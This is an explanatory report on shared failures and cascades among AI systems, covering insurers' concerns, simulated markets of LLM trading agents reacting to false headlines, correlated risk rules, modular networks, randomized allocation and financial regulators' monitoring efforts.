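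Several unrelated outages can fall in the same week by chance. Suppose 100 large organizations each have one serious outage a year on average, at unrelated times. A typical week has about two outages, but 91% of years contain at least one week with five or more. News coverage of such a week can make further outages seem connected.

Outages with no known direct link can still have a common cause. Organizations were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this work. If many organizations install urgent fixes in the same month, more of them than usual will break something. Separating their networks would not prevent this kind of shared failure.

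### Why an insurer is worried

An insurer has a financial interest in whether its customers' failures are independent. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from an AI failure. The expected payout is $10 million a year in either case. If the failures are independent, the annual total exceeds $20 million less than once in 500 years. If they all come from one shared weakness, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

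Insurers often limit such risks by covering customers in different places and industries. Si (2026), in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*, argues that this doesn't work for AI, because organizations everywhere use functionally identical systems.

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on the problem, *The AI resilience challenge*, on November 23, 2026. Cueto describes the two mechanisms it identifies. Concentration occurs when many organizations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation occurs when separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules. The Cloudflare outage is an example of concentration, and the similar errors of different companies' models are an example of correlation.

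Both mechanisms produce shared failures. A company that addresses both could still be vulnerable to a cascade, in which agents pass errors to each other or customers who leave one provider overload another.

The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread, but Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that the zones come with no probabilities. The report is therefore better evidence of what concerns a large insurer than of how great the danger is.

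Zurich's report suggests that governments may need to share the largest losses, as some already do for natural disasters and terrorism. Zurich also has a financial interest in this proposal, because it would reduce what insurers have to pay.

Insurers may still be among the first to detect correlated failures. A company whose AI system wrongly rejects customers sees only its own complaints, while an insurer that covers hundreds of companies could notice similar claims from many of them. The report also treats changes in the insurance market, such as higher premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions, as warnings. In August 2026, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites, insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions.

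## Safeguards against shared failures and cascades

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a stock market with AI trading agents. One false headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. Mixing models from three companies did not prevent the crashes.

They first asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash how they would trade a holding of 300 shares. When the prompt included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding. The models differed more when only the price changed. Luna did nothing, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if the holding was losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

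The three models also reacted differently to some false stories but not others. They all sold in every trial after reading a copy of the fake press release that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in 2000. After a false tweet from a hacked Associated Press account, DeepSeek and Gemini almost always sold, while Luna almost always held.

In the simulated market, each agent owned 300 shares worth $100 each and made a decision every four minutes, following the probabilities measured in the first step. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, but they could buy only a limited number of shares at once. Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a crash. They also ran a test without false news, in which an outside seller pushed the price down by 9.2%. The false headline mainly tests for a shared failure, and the outside sell-off tests for a cascade.

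The table shows the effect of making the agents less alike. All the agents follow DeepSeek's behavior except in the mixed population:

| Change | Headline runs with a crash, 200 agents | Headline runs with a crash, 400 agents | Depth of the outside sell-off, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five investor personalities in the prompts | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
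| Each agent decides at its own interval (1–10 minutes) | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Each sale divided into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |

Mixing models did not help against the headline, because all three usually sold. In the outside sell-off, the mixed population did about as well as the three models did on average when each was alone (12.4%). Steady models joined the selling in Saxena and colleagues' bubble markets, but Luna's agents could not do so here because their recorded behavior ignored prices.

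Staggered timing and divided orders gave the other traders more time to buy, but they only raised the number of agents needed for a crash. With 600 agents on different intervals, 97% of headline runs crashed.

Varying the prompts reduced the shared failure but worsened the cascade for one model. With a single prompt, 400 Luna agents had no effect on the outside sell-off. When a fifth of them had instructions to trade on momentum, they sold as the price fell and deepened the drop to 12.7%.

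### Automatic halts and hard limits

Wang and Saxena then tested three controls that work outside the language model. An automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes when the price falls unusually fast. Hard limits cap each agent's holding and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

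| Control | False headline | Outside sell-off |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The source check works only against false news, and it can fail if a second outlet copies the first. Hard limits stop the cascade, but they can act too late when the headline triggers the selling, because agents sell before they have lost anything. The market still crashed in 6% of the runs with the headline.

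The loss limit became dangerous when a 3% loss triggered a sale instead of a halt. In 400 of 450 runs, the price ended down by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Stop-loss orders protect individual investors, but they extend a cascade when many investors use them.

The trading pause that US exchanges use never took effect in 300 headline runs. The pause depends on how far the price is from its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

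Automatic halts can interrupt agents needlessly in ordinary conditions. In an hour with no shock, the halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A halt also stops agents that would have bought. That did little harm in this market because the other traders always bought when the price was low, but buyers in a real market may disappear in a panic.

Few developers seem to have adopted such controls. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents, and none described a halt that works without waiting for the model. None of the seven with public code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

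### When agents share a risk rule

Agents can also sell together because they follow the same risk rules, even if their models disagree about which stocks to buy. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated agents that manage clients' savings in 20 large US stocks. Adoption, the share of the stock market that the agents manage, ranged from 1% to 15%. Concentration depends on how clients are divided among providers. In the main version, one provider serves 80.5% of clients, matching the largest provider's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

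Each agent's view of a stock has a part that all models share, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to its client. Let h be the client's part, c the share of the rest that all models have in common, and H the sum of the providers' squared market shares. With very many clients:

Effective number of independent views = 1 / [(1−h)(c + (1−c)H)]

Kohli sets h at 0.4 and c at 0.48, taking c from the variance floor that Ross and colleagues measured. H is 0.66, so any number of clients provides the equivalent of about 2.0 independent views. An unlimited number of equal providers would raise this only to 3.5.

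Half of the agents also sell when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss. Kohli measured the fall caused by the agents' own trading in the worst 1% of five-day periods. It was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. The table shows how much different measures changed this figure when they managed 5%:

| Measure | Change in the worst market-wide falls |
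|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| More personal advice (h = 0.8) | +6% |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' combined trading after a surge | −35% |
| Different risk thresholds for different agents | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Changing the agents' views had little effect on market-wide falls because an agent mostly acts on its views by selling one stock to buy another. But the risk rules make many agents sell everything at once.

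Varying the views did reduce crowding, in which many agents buy or sell the same stock. More personal advice reduced the resulting price distortions by 10–15%, while equal providers reduced them by 5% at most. But less crowding could make prices fall slightly more during market-wide selling, because in Kohli's model a price moves with the square root of the unabsorbed buying or selling. Suppose the agents sell one unit of each of two stocks. If neither stock was crowded, both prices fall by 1. If one already had four units of unabsorbed buying and the other four of unabsorbed selling, the first price falls from +2 to +1.73 and the second from −2 to −2.24, an average fall of 0.25.

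The best remedy depended on the risk rule. Giving agents different thresholds worked well when they sold in response to volatility, because the agents all saw the same rise in volatility and slower trading couldn't change that. Slower trading worked better when agents sold in response to losses. The combined measures had no measurable cost to clients, but large random changes to the agents' views lowered clients' risk-adjusted returns by 2.3 percentage points a year.

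Provider diversity helped when only one provider failed. False information lowered the market by 1.05% when it reached only the dominant provider's agents, and by 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how the market was divided among them.

These results depend on Kohli's assumption that an agent's risk rule is unrelated to its provider. If real models set their own risk limits, using more providers could also vary the rules. The simulated agents were simple programs, not language models, and nobody yet has detailed data on how much money real agents manage.

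### Dividing agents into groups

Modularity limits cascades by removing some of the links through which they spread. In food webs, Stouffer and Bascompte (2011) found that compartments helped species persist by limiting the spread of extinctions, and the benefit was larger in more complex webs. *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Gilarranz, 2017) tested the idea with linked populations of springtails, tiny soil animals. In highly modular networks, a disturbance to one population stayed within its module.

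Separation also prevents parts of a network from supporting each other. In a mathematical model of the springtails, more modular networks had smaller total populations when nothing disturbed them, though even a small local disturbance was enough to make modularity worthwhile. *Spatial compartmentation and food web stability* (Mougi, 2018) modeled food webs spread across several habitats and found that moderate migration between habitats could make the whole system much more stable than strict separation did.

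AI agents face a similar trade-off when they correct each other. In Niu and colleagues' example, votes among 17 agents were 90% accurate. Splitting the agents into groups of five would lower accuracy to 76%.

The size of the groups matters too. *Modularity and stability in ecological communities* (Grilli, Rogers and Allesina, 2016) compared modular and random networks with the same number of links. When members helped each other on average, two equal modules were no more stable than a random network, and unequal modules were less stable. Suppose 100 agents have ten links each. If they split into separate groups of 80 and 20, with the same total number of links and equal density in both groups, each agent in the larger group has about 12 links, which gives that group more feedback than before. An organization that separates agents should therefore remove the links between groups without adding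 links inside them.

Modularity offers little protection against shared failures. A false headline that reaches ten separate groups can start a failure in each one. In Nagaraj and Lee's work, separate groups reduced joint losses only because each group had its own periods of stress.

### Lotteries for scarce places

Unconnected institutions can still all reject the same person. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose partly randomizing these decisions when there are too few places for everyone who deserves one.

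Suppose five employers use the same ranking of 200 applicants, and each has 50 interview slots. Without a lottery, all five interview the same 50 people. In one version of the proposal, each employer interviews the top 25 and fills the other 25 slots by a separate lottery among the next 50, with better odds for higher scores. The applicants ranked 40th and 60th then each have roughly an even chance with each employer, and about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of being rejected by all five. Without the lottery, the 40th would have had five interviews and the 60th none.

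Jain and colleagues found in simulations that lotteries of this kind could reduce the number of people rejected everywhere by more than 20% while lowering the expected quality of selections by about 2%. They also used data on unemployed people in Switzerland to choose who should get help. When a model selected the quarter of people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year, it was right about 63% of the time. Assigning half the places by lottery near the cutoff lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points, because the model could barely distinguish the people on either side.

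An alternative is to train several models on different random parts of the data. People selected by every model get a place, and a lottery fills the remaining places, with odds that depend on how many models selected each person. For one type of model, the lottery filled 32% of the places and lowered accuracy by just 0.2 points.

The benefit depends on each employer running its own lottery. If all five used the same result, they would again reject the same people. Hedden and Raghavan's argument implies that when each person can take only one job and every vacancy gets filled, lotteries can change who is left without a job but not how many people are. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries for criminal trials, where each defendant has a right to a judgment on the facts. Lotteries are also a poor fit for fraud checks, since a bank has no fixed number of accounts to allocate and a lottery would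 let in more fraudsters.

### Training models whose errors don't coincide

Cohen and colleagues study whether a developer can train several accurate models on one dataset without all of them being wrong about the same person. This depends on the source of the errors.

If the data lack a rare group, only more data can reliably help. For a group that makes up one in 1,000 people, a sample needs about 4,600 people to reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%, and about 6,900 to reduce it to 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction takes another 2,300 people. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to train accurate models grows in this way whatever the training method.

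If the errors come from random choices during training, a developer can reduce them by training again on the same data with new random choices. The proof covers methods whose prediction about a given person rarely changes when the data change but the random choices stay the same. Let ρ be the largest chance of such a change, and let q, which must be below one half, be the chance that a single training run gets the person wrong. For at least a fraction 1−√ρ of datasets:

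Chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.0001 and five models, the chance that all five are wrong is at most 0.04% for at least 99% of datasets. Five copies of one model would all be wrong 10% of the time. A method with such stable predictions still produces varied models. If changing the data makes little difference, most of the remaining errors must come from the method's random choices, and each new run may avoid them.

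The amount of data needed grows roughly with 1/ρ², so reducing ρ from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about 10,000 times as much data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that training each model on a separate sample is usually more practical. Even with a fixed amount of data, two models trained on separate halves can have a better guarantee against joint errors than one model trained on everything and used twice, though each may be less accurate alone. The theory covers yes-or-no classifiers, and nobody has shown that it applies to large language models.

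### What financial authorities ask for

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published a report on monitoring AI in October 2025. It lists dependence on outside suppliers and correlations in markets among the main vulnerabilities. According to A-Team Insight, the report gives supervisors separate indicators for the two. But Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the board's view that monitoring is at an "early stage" and that both vulnerabilities are particularly hard to track, partly because data are limited.

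More recent proposals focus on suppliers. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, lists 12 practices, including managing supplier concentration and planning for business continuity (Orrick, 2026). Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* notes that the board does not intend them as an international standard, and its decisions are not legally binding. In an August letter, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, called for resilience among critical suppliers, according to an FSB summary (2026).

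Some binding rules for algorithmic trading are closer to the controls that worked in the simulations. Wang and Saxena point out that a US rule requires brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and that European rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. But a limit on each account may not prevent a crash caused by many small sales. If 400 agents each place an order to sell 300 shares in the same four minutes, every order could still be within the limits.

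Counting providers shows how many users would suffer if one provider went offline or an attacker compromised it. It is a poor guide to market-wide selling. Kohli created 240 simulated economies and used data from the first half of each to predict the worst falls in the second half. An R² of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and 0 would be no better than always guessing the average:

| Measure used for the prediction | R² |
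|---|---|
| Concentration of providers | −0.01 |
| Similarity of the agents' views | 0.12 |
| Share of the market that agents manage | 0.23 |
| Index based on the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices | 0.56 |

The test favors the index because Kohli based the index's formula on the same theory of prices as the simulated economies. But supervisors could realistically collect the information used in the index. Trading platforms could add up their clients' trades using encryption that reveals only the total, with a little random noise added to protect individuals. In Kohli's simulations with at least a million clients, a trading cap based on the noisy total worked about as well as one based on the exact total.

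Supervisors could also test for shared failures by giving firms' agents the same false reports and counting how often they all make the same mistake. Wang and Saxena's three models all sold every time after the fake Emulex release. Counting providers would not have revealed this, because the models came from three different companies. Supervisors would need to use more than one report, since the hacked tweet alone would have made Luna look like a reliable safeguard. To look for cascades, they would also have to let the agents trade with each other in a simulated market.
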